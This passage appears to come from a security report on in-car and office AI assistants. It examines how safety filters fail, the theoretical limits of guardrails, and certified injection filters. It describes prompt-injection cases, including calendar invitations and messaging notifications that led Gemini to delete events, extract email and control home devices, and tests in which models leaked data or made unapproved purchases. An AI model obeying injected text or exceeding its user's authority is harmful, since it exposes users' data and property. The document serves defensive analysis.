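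Outsiders made about 198,000 attempts to attack this version in an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk flaw, meaning an attack that drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The earlier design had shown 13 such flaws in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This version is probably more robust than the earlier design, but the count of flaws alone does not establish that.

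Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the finished system. Participants in the bounty programme found none for an intermediate version either, but experts working outside the programme broke that version with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss what a better-equipped attacker would find. Most people could not carry out an attack that takes experts that much work, so these filters are still valuable against casual misuse.

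The tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms arose again when Anthropic reinstated its model Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier, after withdrawing the model in June 2026. The classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that led to US export controls on the model in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That rate is weak evidence of how well it would block a new technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company had already told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it adapted its classifiers to new threats.

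False alarms can also concentrate in one subject. Before the withdrawal, independent testers found that Fable 5's safeguards refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that this happened every time on the programming benchmark ProgramBench. A carmaker that looked only at the average false-alarm rate might overlook a similar cluster in its own product, such as questions from drivers who have locked themselves out, which are much the same as those thieves ask.

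### Theoretical limits

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter that judges the meaning of a model's output can be fully secure. Their main proof assumes that a filter that forbids a text for its meaning must also forbid any translated or encoded version that the user can decode. They also assume that the model can rewrite its answer in whatever form the user asks for, and that the filter reads only the output and has no information about which forms this user can decode.

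Under these assumptions, any permitted text could be a forbidden one in disguise. The filter cannot rule this out for any particular text, so it can be consistent only if it forbids everything or permits everything.

A filter doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. The proof requires a filter to forbid any text that could be disguised, however unlikely that is, whereas a real filter works with probabilities and can stop most attacks without being certain about any of them. Glukhov and colleagues write that machine learning can make a filter harder to bypass, but argue that it cannot provide a guarantee.

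Their assumption about the model's ability has become more realistic since 2023, when models often made mistakes in such rewriting. Disguising text still reduces a model's accuracy, however. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attack techniques that disguise text. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may thus receive a much worse answer, although the difference between the two techniques suggests that there may be another that reduces accuracy less.

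The best systems no longer fit the assumption that a filter reads only the output. An exchange classifier also reads the request, which may contain the key for decoding a disguised output. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result does not cover such filters. They also left out filters that use a model's internal numbers, as Anthropic's probe does.

Two of their other arguments apply more broadly. One uses Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so strictly speaking it does not apply to real ones, but it does help explain why malicious software remains hard to detect after decades of work. The other argument is that a user can combine harmless answers from separate conversations into something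 harmful, which a filter that examines each conversation alone cannot detect. The user must already know how to combine the answers, which limits the danger but does not remove it.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion from the amount of computation a filter can afford. Their central theorem is about filters that check prompts, and it depends on four conditions:

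- The filter runs much faster than the model it protects.
- The filter has no access to the model's internal workings while in use.
- Users send a wide variety of innocent prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but that take a fixed amount of computation to solve, however many computers work on them in parallel.

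Under these conditions, Ball and colleagues prove that there can be a model for which no such filter works. Some prompts would contain a harmful request that the model has enough time to uncover but the filter does not, so the filter could not tell these prompts from innocent ones.

The speed condition is realistic. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) explains that filters usually run on a smaller, less capable model because they have to assess prompts quickly. A filter as powerful as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares filters to the firewalls that screen website traffic for known attacks, which it considers a useful safety net but no replacement for a secure application.

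The weaker point is the model in the proof, which Ball and colleagues designed specifically to uncover such requests. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They prove that some models cannot be protected in this way, but not that the model in any actual car is one of them. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum, which used a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

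Another theorem in the paper covers output filters. It is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter reads both the prompt and the answer and uses more computing power than the model. But Ball and colleagues assume that the harm in an answer is itself hard to recognise, as in a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. They agree that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, as with a plain insult.

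These theorems depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions. The oldest type of time-lock puzzle would fail against a large quantum computer. Newer ones use Learning With Errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers consider a candidate for resisting such machines. If the assumptions turned out to be false, the theorems would lose their support, but existing filters would not be any more accurate.

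Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs access to a model's internals to be safe. Anthropic's probe has that access, so the theorem about prompt filters does not rule it out, but this does not prove that the probe works. A carmaker that rents a model through a cloud service normally cannot build such a probe, because it never receives the model's internal numbers.

### A certified missed-attack rate

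A filter that sometimes fails can still be useful if its owner knows how often it fails. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to guarantee a limit on missed attacks for a common kind of filter, a general-purpose LLM whose system prompt tells it to answer either "block" or "allow". Such a filter gives no score, so it has no threshold to adjust, and its owner can tune it only by rewriting the prompt.

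Let R be the share of attacks that the filter misses, and U the share of legitimate texts that it lets through. The owner chooses a limit α for missed attacks and an accepted chance δ that the guarantee is wrong. The aim is to find the prompt with the highest U for which R ≤ α, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The simpler of two procedures has four steps:

1. Divide a collection of labelled attacks and legitimate texts into separate sets for training, certification and final testing.
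2. Have an LLM write 20 candidate prompts using only the training set.
3. Run each candidate on the certification set, count the attacks it misses, and calculate an upper limit for its true rate.
4. Discard every candidate whose upper limit exceeds α, and choose the one that lets through the most legitimate texts. If none is left, certify nothing.

The upper limit accounts for the chance that a filter does well on a small sample by luck. For a candidate that misses none of m attacks, the limit is 1 − β^(1/m), where β is the accepted chance of error for that candidate. With 20 candidates and δ = 10%, β is 0.5% for each, because the best of 20 is more likely to have done well by luck than a single candidate is. To earn a certificate, a candidate would have to catch 51 attacks out of 51 for α = 10%, or 528 out of 528 for α = 1%.

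The other procedure writes its prompts one at a time, using earlier results to improve the next. Reusing the certification data this way would normally invalidate the guarantee, so the procedure releases only limited information from it. It found a certifiable prompt in all twelve prompt-injection settings tested, while the simpler procedure did so in only eight.

These results are from the more elaborate procedure, with GPT-5.4 mini as the filter. The test collection contains emails, web pages and similar material, much like the messages an in-car assistant might read. Some of it contains hidden instructions.

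| Limit on missed attacks (α) | Attacks missed in the final test | Legitimate texts let through |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial prompt) | 38% | 93% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 10% | 1% | 78% |

The missed-attack rate stayed within the limit each time. Keeping it there caused many false alarms, which the certificate does not restrict. If the strictest filter also blocked 22% of legitimate messages in the base-rate example, it would raise about 220,000 false alarms. It did much better on a smaller collection of attacks typed directly by users, where it missed 4% of them and let through 94% of the legitimate messages.

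The guarantee only applies to new attacks drawn from the same mix as the certification data. Suppose a tenth of the attacks in that mix are of one unusual type, and the filter misses all of these but catches everything else. Its missed-attack rate is 10%, so with enough data it could earn a certificate for a limit slightly above that. If attackers learn about the gap and all switch to the unusual type, the filter will miss 100% of attacks, even though the certificate is still correct for the old mix. Jawad and colleagues state this limit and add that a change in the users or in the model behind the filter can also void the guarantee.

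The paper does test one form of persistence, in which an attacker may make up to 100 attempts at each attack and needs only one to get through. Prompts from two ordinary optimisation methods missed about 80% of attacks, while the prompt certified for α = 10% missed no more than 7%. In the regular test, the certified prompt had missed 2% of single attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 of them would succeed 87% of the time, so the filter evidently tends to give the same answer to repeated versions of one attack. However, this filter used the older GPT-4o mini and let through only 58% of legitimate texts. The paper also offers no guarantee against an attacker who studies each refusal and changes the approach, which is a much more complex strategy than repetition.

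A certificate is probably most useful for measuring ordinary quality, such as checking that a new version of a filter is no worse than the last on known attacks. Keeping it meaningful would require fresh examples of current attacks, and these cannot include attacks that nobody has noticed yet.

### Harmful content and unauthorised disclosure

The filters discussed so far look for texts that are harmful in themselves. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so a filter can learn to recognise them from the words. The harm from unauthorised disclosure depends instead on who receives the information.

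Suppose an office assistant with access to a company's personnel files writes, "Anna earns €72,000 a year." This is a proper answer to the payroll manager but a breach of confidence if it goes to one of Anna's colleagues. A filter that receives only the sentence must give it the same score in both cases. If the filter blocks the sentence in a share b of cases, its false-alarm rate for entitled readers is b and its missed-disclosure rate for everyone else is 1 − b, so the two rates always add up to 100%. Moving the threshold lowers one rate only by raising the other. A more capable model would do no better, because the right decision depends on who receives the sentence, and that information is not in the text.

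Letting the filter read the request as well helps only if the request reveals who is asking. A colleague can type the same question as the payroll manager, and claiming to be the payroll manager does not prove it. In a car, the right answer can change even when the driver stays the same. For example, the assistant should announce the psychiatrist appointment only when no colleagues are in the car.

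Many companies use filters to prevent leaks. Palo Alto Networks describes output filters for data loss prevention, which block or redact personal details and confidential business data. These filters are useful when nobody should receive a certain kind of information, such as credit card numbers from a public chatbot. A personal assistant, however, exists largely to give people private information. A filter that removed every phone number would also stop the driver from getting Anna's number.

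Jawad and colleagues tested a more targeted filter, which receives a list of protected items with each reply. With the initial prompt, the filter missed 52% of disclosures. With the two certified prompts, it missed 15% and 22%, and let through 97% and 96% of legitimate replies. The list gives the filter facts missing from the reply, and the improvement shows that better prompts help it use them. But the list specifies only what is protected, not from whom, so the payroll manager and Anna's colleague would need different lists.

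A developer could give the filter a separate list for each reader, based on the company's records of who may open which file. The filter would then have the relevant facts, provided the assistant had identified the reader correctly. But the company's software could use the same records to avoid fetching Anna's salary for anyone who may not see it. That lookup is exact, so having a model compare the finished reply with the list adds a chance of error.

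Tool calls pose the same problem. A call that sends the salary file to an outside address may have exactly the same text whether the user asked for it or an email misled the model into writing it.

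## How an assistant's own access to data is turned against its user

An access token doesn't show the mail provider who prompted a request. Suppose an email to the driver makes the model write a tool call that forwards other emails to a stranger. The assistant presents the same token as when it looks for Anna's message, so the provider forwards the mail. The attacker only had to email the driver, without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

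### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who tries to override the developer's rules by talking to the assistant, like the student who demands the answer from a maths tutor. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions into something the assistant will read on someone else's behalf, such as an email, a web page or a calendar invitation, so the attacker needs no access to the assistant. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) points out that direct injection targets the application, for instance by making a company's chatbot grant discounts, while indirect injection targets the person using it. This distinction is slightly less clear in a car, where a passenger can talk to an assistant that has access to the driver's accounts.

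*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) uses the term "prompt injection" more narrowly. Willison, a software developer, coined it for applications that mix trusted and untrusted text. He calls it jailbreaking when someone directly tricks a model into producing forbidden content. He worries that developers who confuse the two will dismiss prompt injection, since they don't much mind if a model embarrasses its maker by giving out a recipe for napalm. Filters that look for dangerous knowledge, like the ones Anthropic built against weapons instructions, are also of little use here, because a request to forward ten emails contains none.

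### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Security engineers knew of this kind of failure long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. One directory held both the billing records and a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. The engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could collect statistics on its own use. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

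A confused deputy is a program misled into using its legitimate powers by someone who lacks them. Hardy's example is a compiler that had some permissions from the customer who ran it and others from the company. He traces the confusion to these two sources of authority, because the compiler had no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody later added a permission elsewhere in the system.

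Hardy considered making the compiler check the file names that customers supplied, but rejected the idea because the check would need an update for every new sensitive file, and some people had good reasons to write to that directory. He proposed using capabilities instead. A capability both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not direct it to the billing file without having a capability for that file. Hardy was not a neutral judge of this solution, since he worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on the same principle. But his account of what went wrong does not depend on whether capabilities are the best solution.

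The in-car assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the driver's authority over the mailbox, and it acts on text written by people without that authority. Its position is worse in one respect, because nobody can list all the wordings that would mislead a model. The compiler followed fixed code, so an engineer could in principle have worked out in advance which file names would cause trouble.

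### Why prompt injection may be permanent

On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body that advises on computer security, published an argument that companies should not wait for a complete cure. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares the problem with an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language in which programs give commands to databases. A carelessly written web shop pastes whatever a customer types into such a command, so a customer who types a piece of SQL can make the database reveal or change its contents. Willison named prompt injection after this attack because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, agrees that they look alike but thinks the resemblance misleads people about the remedy. His argument has five steps:

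1. SQL injection works when a database executes data as if it were an instruction.
2. A database can rule this out, because it processes instructions and data differently. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the customer's text separately, and the database never executes the text, whatever it contains.
3. An LLM makes no such distinction. It only predicts the next token from all the text so far.
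4. Filters, special training and markers around untrusted text try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. They make attacks harder, but may never prevent them all.
5. Developers should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed, and limit what a misled model can do. If an application cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong choice for it.

David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". For a system that can call tools, he advises developers to estimate the damage as if the attacker had direct access to those tools. For the in-car assistant, they would estimate what a stranger could do with the driver's mailbox, calendar and window controls.

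SQL injection can be prevented, but it still peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications.

The description of LLMs is also accurate, since even role markers work only through training. But the lack of a built-in separation between instructions and data does not determine how often a model will obey a stranger's email. The model could still learn to ignore such instructions so reliably that the remaining failures hardly mattered. David C leaves room for this by writing only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

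### How well the newest models resist

Training has made models much more resistant since he wrote. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks generated by an automated attacker called GPT-Red, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has reported similar progress. In July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Both companies also used a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan that measures how often at least one of several attempts succeeds.

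| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect attacks, average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts (OpenAI's figures) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts (Anthropic's figures) | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |

The companies may have used different sets of attacks or different safeguards, so the table is better for comparing each newer model with its predecessor than for ranking the companies. Anthropic has since released stronger models and described one of them, Claude Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

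These large improvements weaken any claim that training can do little about the problem. However, OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, which may partly explain why Astra did so well against GPT-Red's attacks. The Gray Swan attacks came from outside the company, but they date from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so the results show how the model handles existing attacks but not how it would hold up against people who had time to study it.

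Zero successes in 129 scenarios also doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, the formula for certifying filters, 1 − β^(1/m), would give an upper limit of about 2.3% for the true rate, with a 5% chance of error. Like a filter's certificate, that limit only holds for attacks like the ones in the test.

Indirect attacks still succeed more often than direct ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. Its failure rate for indirect attacks was about 75 times as high. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, so the gap between its two rates is smaller but has not closed. A plausible reason for the gap is that the model has to use the information in a fetched email, such as the fact that Anna will be late, while ignoring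 any instruction she was not authorised to give.

### Why a low rate can still be too high

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts. At Astra's average rate of 0.21%, about a fifth as high, the probability over 100 attempts is about 19%, and an even chance takes 330 attempts, roughly five times as many. The lower rate helps against an attacker who must write to one particular driver, but much less against one who can automate the attempts.

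But real attempts are not independent. Failure rates for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show how much this changes the result. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives these rates after one, ten and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
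| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

After ten attempts, the attackers' success rate was nearly as high as the formula predicts, but after 100 it was far lower than predicted. (It is a coincidence that this rate is also 63%.) Attacks presumably succeeded quickly in some situations and failed in others however often they were repeated. The formula therefore overestimates the effect of repeated attempts, though in this test they still raised the success rate more than thirteenfold.

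Safeguards around the model only partly protect against repeated attacks. In one test from a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026, VentureBeat reported, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

For a carmaker, the number of attempts also depends on the number of cars. If an attacker sent one email to each of 100,000 drivers, a success rate of 0.21% would mean 210 misled assistants on average. That rate covers many different attacks, however, and all the cars of a model line probably run the same model with the same system prompt, so a particular email would more likely succeed in a large share of the cars or in almost none. An attacker who found an email that worked could use it widely, though the carmaker could block it everywhere with one update after discovering it.

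None of these rates is the probability of a real breach, as TechRepublic notes about OpenAI's figures. For a breach to happen, the driver must also ask about their mail while the attacker's message is there, and the assistant must have a function worth misusing. Failed attempts may also reveal the attacker. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Logging helps less if attackers can practise on their own accounts.

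Willison criticises products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web application security. A web developer can expect a correct fix for most flaws to work every time, as a parameterised query does against SQL injection. A model that resists 99.79% of attacks is much better than those products, but some attacks still succeed.

### Text that should influence the assistant

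Developers can impose the separation outside the model, in the software that carries out its tool calls. This is consistent with the NCSC's argument, and David C himself recommends it, citing designs from Google and the university ETH Zurich. His claim that LLMs are inherently confusable is about the model, and a company can still build an application in which a confused model does little harm. Capabilities would have protected Tymshare's bills in the same way, without requiring a more intelligent compiler.

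This separation is harder than it sounds because the analogy with databases fails in another way. A web shop never wants a customer's text to decide which command the database runs, but the driver in the running example does want something like that. By saying "If Anna has written that she's running late, move our meeting", the driver asks the assistant to let Anna's email determine whether the calendar changes. A design that prevented emails from influencing actions at all would be safe, but it would make this request impossible.

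The software therefore has to distinguish the influence the driver authorised from the influence they did not. Anna may cause one meeting to move, but she may not make the assistant forward the mailbox. The distinction is easy to make for the driver's sentence, because it names the person, the condition and the action. But people also say things like "deal with my email while I drive", which leaves almost everything to the model. David C relays a simple rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Applied strictly, the rule would stop a stranger's email from changing the calendar, but it would also stop Anna's unless she had permission to edit the calendar.

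### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison describes a simpler test, which needs no estimate of how often a model fails. An attacker can use an assistant to steal data when it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to send information out

He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises users to avoid it. If one of the three is missing, an injection may still succeed, but the attacker gets no data from it. The in-car assistant can easily have all three.

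| Condition | In the car | What the driver would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Mail, calendar, contacts, location | Any answer about Anna or the meeting |
| Untrusted content | Emails, text messages, invitations, web pages | Hearing new messages on the road |
| A way out | Replies, invitations, requests to websites | Answering messages by voice |

The route by which data leaves is the easiest to overlook. A tool for sending email is an obvious route, but Willison warns that loading an image from a website, or showing the user a link to click, can also pass information to whoever runs the site. The assistant in the running example has no tool for writing emails, but moving a meeting normally notifies the other participants, so it still causes messages to leave the car.

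The route by which data leaves is often also the easiest condition to remove. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers demonstrated such data theft between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack, Amazon Q and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. Almost all the vendors fixed the problem promptly, usually by blocking that route. After such a fix, an attacker's instructions could still mislead the model, but the data could no longer get out. The demonstrations prove that the products were vulnerable, but not that criminals exploited them.

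A vendor can make this repair only for combinations of tools that it controls. Many assistants now accept tools from other companies through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. One tool might read private files while another fetches web pages, and neither company would know that a user had installed both. GitHub's official connector was dangerous even on its own, because it could read public comments that anyone could write, open private code and publish text. A carmaker that lets drivers add outside services to its assistant would have to check what those services can do together, because each could be harmless alone.

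The three conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker can open a window or delete an appointment without access to private data or a way to send anything out. The assistant only has to read untrusted content and have access to a function worth misusing. If a carmaker blocks every way to send data out, the driver's correspondence is protected, but an attacker can still open the windows.

### Gemini and the calendar invitation

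Nassi and colleagues, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, showed both kinds of harm in tests of Google's Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. In each of their 14 scenarios, an attacker shares an email, a calendar invitation or a document with the victim. The attack takes effect only when the victim asks the assistant an ordinary question about their messages, meetings or files.

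The attacks had five classes of consequences. Some planted content in the current conversation, and some in the assistant's long-term memory, where it could affect later conversations. Others misused the assistant's tools, started other agents within Gemini, or launched other apps on the phone. The researchers deleted calendar events, extracted emails and meeting details, located the user, and streamed video of the user through Zoom. They also opened the windows and switched on the boiler in an apartment. They carried out all of these attacks in their own accounts and homes.

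The threat ratings use an adapted version of ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive security standard that BMW's researchers also drew on for in-car assistants. A threat's impact is the worst of its ratings for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The scores cover equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and how much the victim has to do.

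An attack that anyone with a laptop can prepare in a day and launch at any time earns four scores of 3. If the attacker must know the victim's email address and the victim must ask a routine question, the other two scores are 2. The average is 16/6, or 2.67, and under the method, an average of 2.4 or more means "very likely". Opening a window in the user's home counts as a severe impact, since a burglar could climb in. A very likely attack with a severe impact poses a very high risk. The paper's example of the highest impact is someone taking control of the user's car while it is moving.

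By this method, 73% of the threats they analysed posed a high to critical risk. The figure measures how practical the attacks are and how much damage they could do, not how often they occur. Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that few such attacks had appeared outside research, which is one reason the industry had considered the risk low. Averaging the six scores can also hide an obstacle. An attack that needs extensive cooperation from the victim scores 0 for that factor, but if it scored 3 on the other five, it would average 2.5 and still count as very likely.

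The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its reply, although the researchers had sent it videos of all 14. It then deployed several defences before they published:

- more requests for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions
- stricter handling of web addresses
- classifiers that detect prompt injection

Nassi and colleagues estimate that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Of these measures, only the classifiers are guardrails. Confirmation lets the user decide whether an action goes ahead, and restrictions on web addresses block one route for data to leave, even if the model has been misled.

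### A message the driver does not hear

SafeBreach soon found another weakness, in which an attacker's instructions arrived through notifications from messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, as SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* describes. The attacker could have controlled smart-home devices, started Zoom calls, faked messages from a trusted contact, or altered the assistant's long-term memory so that the effect persisted. SafeBreach told Google in August 2025, Google fixed the flaw in mid-November by improving its classifiers, and SafeBreach published the details in June 2026.

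By June 2025 Google had told the calendar researchers that it had several layers of defence. Two months later SafeBreach reported an attack that got past Google's safeguards through a different source of text. This partly supports David C's view that blocking malicious content is never finished, since each new kind of content an assistant reads gives attackers another place to write. But the researchers found the flaw first, and Google closed it before they published. Neither they nor Google reported any victims.

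SecurityWeek considers the flaw especially worrying for people who use Gemini hands-free, for example while driving. The assistant could process instructions that it did not read aloud. Someone looking at a phone might notice a strange message, but a driver who only listens cannot compare what the assistant received with what it said. Requests for confirmation also lose some of their value in a car, because a driver in traffic may well say yes to a short question without thinking, particularly if the assistant asks several times on every trip.

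### The Instagram support assistant

Only researchers attacked the assistant in the Gemini studies, but in spring 2026 real attackers used Meta's AI Support Assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Meta had rolled out the assistant in March, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. One of its tasks was to help people who could not get into their accounts. Between 17 April and 31 May, the attackers got it to send them password reset links for other people's accounts. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected. The attackers defaced the dormant Obama White House account and the account of a senior member of the US Space Force, and they advertised stolen account names for sale.

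Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the assistant worked as intended and that the fault was in separate code, which should have checked whether the email address a person supplied was the one on record for the account. Because this check failed, the system sent the link to any address it received. Press reports instead described a chatbot that hackers had tricked.

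If Meta's explanation is right, this was not a prompt injection, because the attackers did not need to override the developer's instructions to the model. It was still a confused deputy problem, because the support system could start a password reset for any account and did so for people who had no right to one. A better guardrail would probably have helped little, since people who have lost access to an old mailbox often ask for a link at a new address, and the attackers' requests looked the same. Meta has an interest in blaming a bug, which sounds easier to fix than a model that can be tricked. But the fix it announced, checking the address before any reset begins, would stop the attack in either case.

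The intruders could have seen direct messages, dates of birth, contact details and linked accounts, but Meta does not know what they looked at. They could not log in to accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The victim count is probably an upper limit, because Meta's figure for Nebraska includes some resets that the real owners may have requested.

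Meta wrote that on 31 May, the day it discovered the attacks, it switched off the assistant and cancelled the outstanding links. Two days later, more users reported that they had lost access, and members of the hackers' chat groups claimed that the method still worked. Some of those users may have been locked out by Meta's own security check, which blocked affected accounts until their owners identified themselves. On 12 June, Meta told users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that it had fixed the bug.

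Human support staff fall for such requests too, as Ian Goldin, a researcher at the network company Lumen, pointed out to Krebs on Security (2026). This raises a fair objection to the NCSC's argument. If companies accept employees whom a caller can deceive, it seems odd to demand an assistant that nobody can deceive.

Companies do not rely on their employees' judgement alone, however. A bank clerk may need a colleague's approval for a large transfer, and the bank's software refuses some transactions no matter how convincing the customer is. The comparison therefore supports the NCSC's advice to limit what a deputy can do. Assistants also fail on a larger scale. A caller who fools one support worker must start again with the next, who may be more suspicious, while every conversation with Meta's assistant ran through the same faulty code. The attacks continued for more than six weeks before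 Meta discovered them.

### When nobody is attacking

An assistant can also reveal private information without any attacker. Suppose a personnel manager saved a salary list in a folder that everyone in the company can open, to share it quickly with one colleague. This did no harm for years because nobody else knew the file was there. Then the company introduces an office assistant that searches everything the user's account can open. When an employee asks what a project leader typically earns, the assistant answers from the list.

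This is oversharing. The employee asked a reasonable question, the assistant identified them correctly, and the company's records give them permission to open the file. The file used to be protected by being hard to find, and a good search tool removes that protection. The better the assistant is at finding relevant documents, the more of these forgotten permissions it will expose.

Checking permissions before the assistant fetches a file does not help when those permissions are wrong. A more accurate content filter would not help either, because nobody recorded whom the personnel manager meant to give access to the list. Someone has to correct the permissions, mark the file as confidential or exclude the folder from the assistant's search.

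Drivers can run into the same problem through shared calendars. A colleague may give the driver access to her calendar for one project and then forget about it. The assistant might later read out her medical appointment as the reason she cannot meet on Thursday, and every passenger in the car would hear it.

An assistant may also send information to the wrong place by mistake. OpenAI tests for this in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project-management and sales software. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed data improperly in 14.1% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 4.3%. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary user should expect.

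OpenAI then repeated the tests with a written policy that told the models when to pause and ask the user for approval. Sol's rate of improper disclosure fell to 8.8%, while Astra's was practically unchanged at 4.5%. The policy reduced unauthorised transactions, such as purchases that nobody had approved, in both models, from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra and from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can easily recognise that a purchase needs approval. When it attaches the wrong one of two similar files, it has no such signal, because the text it has read makes the action look like the one the user wanted.

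Excess access also makes deliberate attacks worse. An attacker whose indirect injection reaches an employee's assistant can draw on every file the employee could technically open, including the forgotten salary list. Anyone who signs in to that employee's account with a stolen password can do the same.

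## Stolen credentials and weak accounts around the assistant

Besides passwords, the company that runs an assistant has administrator accounts, keys for its cloud services and a store of access tokens that may cover all of its customers. An attacker who obtains any of these could reach the data without going through the model.

### Who is asking and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person or program may do. Either can fail while the other works. If a thief signs in to the driver's mail account with a stolen password, authentication fails because the provider takes the thief for the driver. Authorization still works, since the driver is allowed to read that mail. In the case of the forgotten salary list, authorization failed. The office assistant identified the employee correctly, but the folder's permissions gave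 that employee too much access.

When someone asks a car's voice assistant for email, the car has to identify the speaker, and the mail provider has to decide whether to release the mail. The wake phrase doesn't identify the speaker, since any passenger can say it. The mail provider has no contact with the speaker and relies on the assistant's access token both to identify the user and to decide whether to release the mail.

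### How an assistant obtains an access token

Many mail and office services issue tokens through OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to an account at another service. In the running example, the driver would go through it once, when setting up the assistant:

1. The driver chooses to connect a mail account, and the carmaker's app opens the mail provider's own sign-in page.
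2. The driver signs in there, with a second proof of identity if the account requires one. The carmaker never receives the password.
3. The provider lists the permissions that the assistant is requesting, and the driver approves them.
4. The provider sends the assistant's server a temporary code, which the server exchanges for an access token.
5. The server stores the token for later requests to the mailbox.

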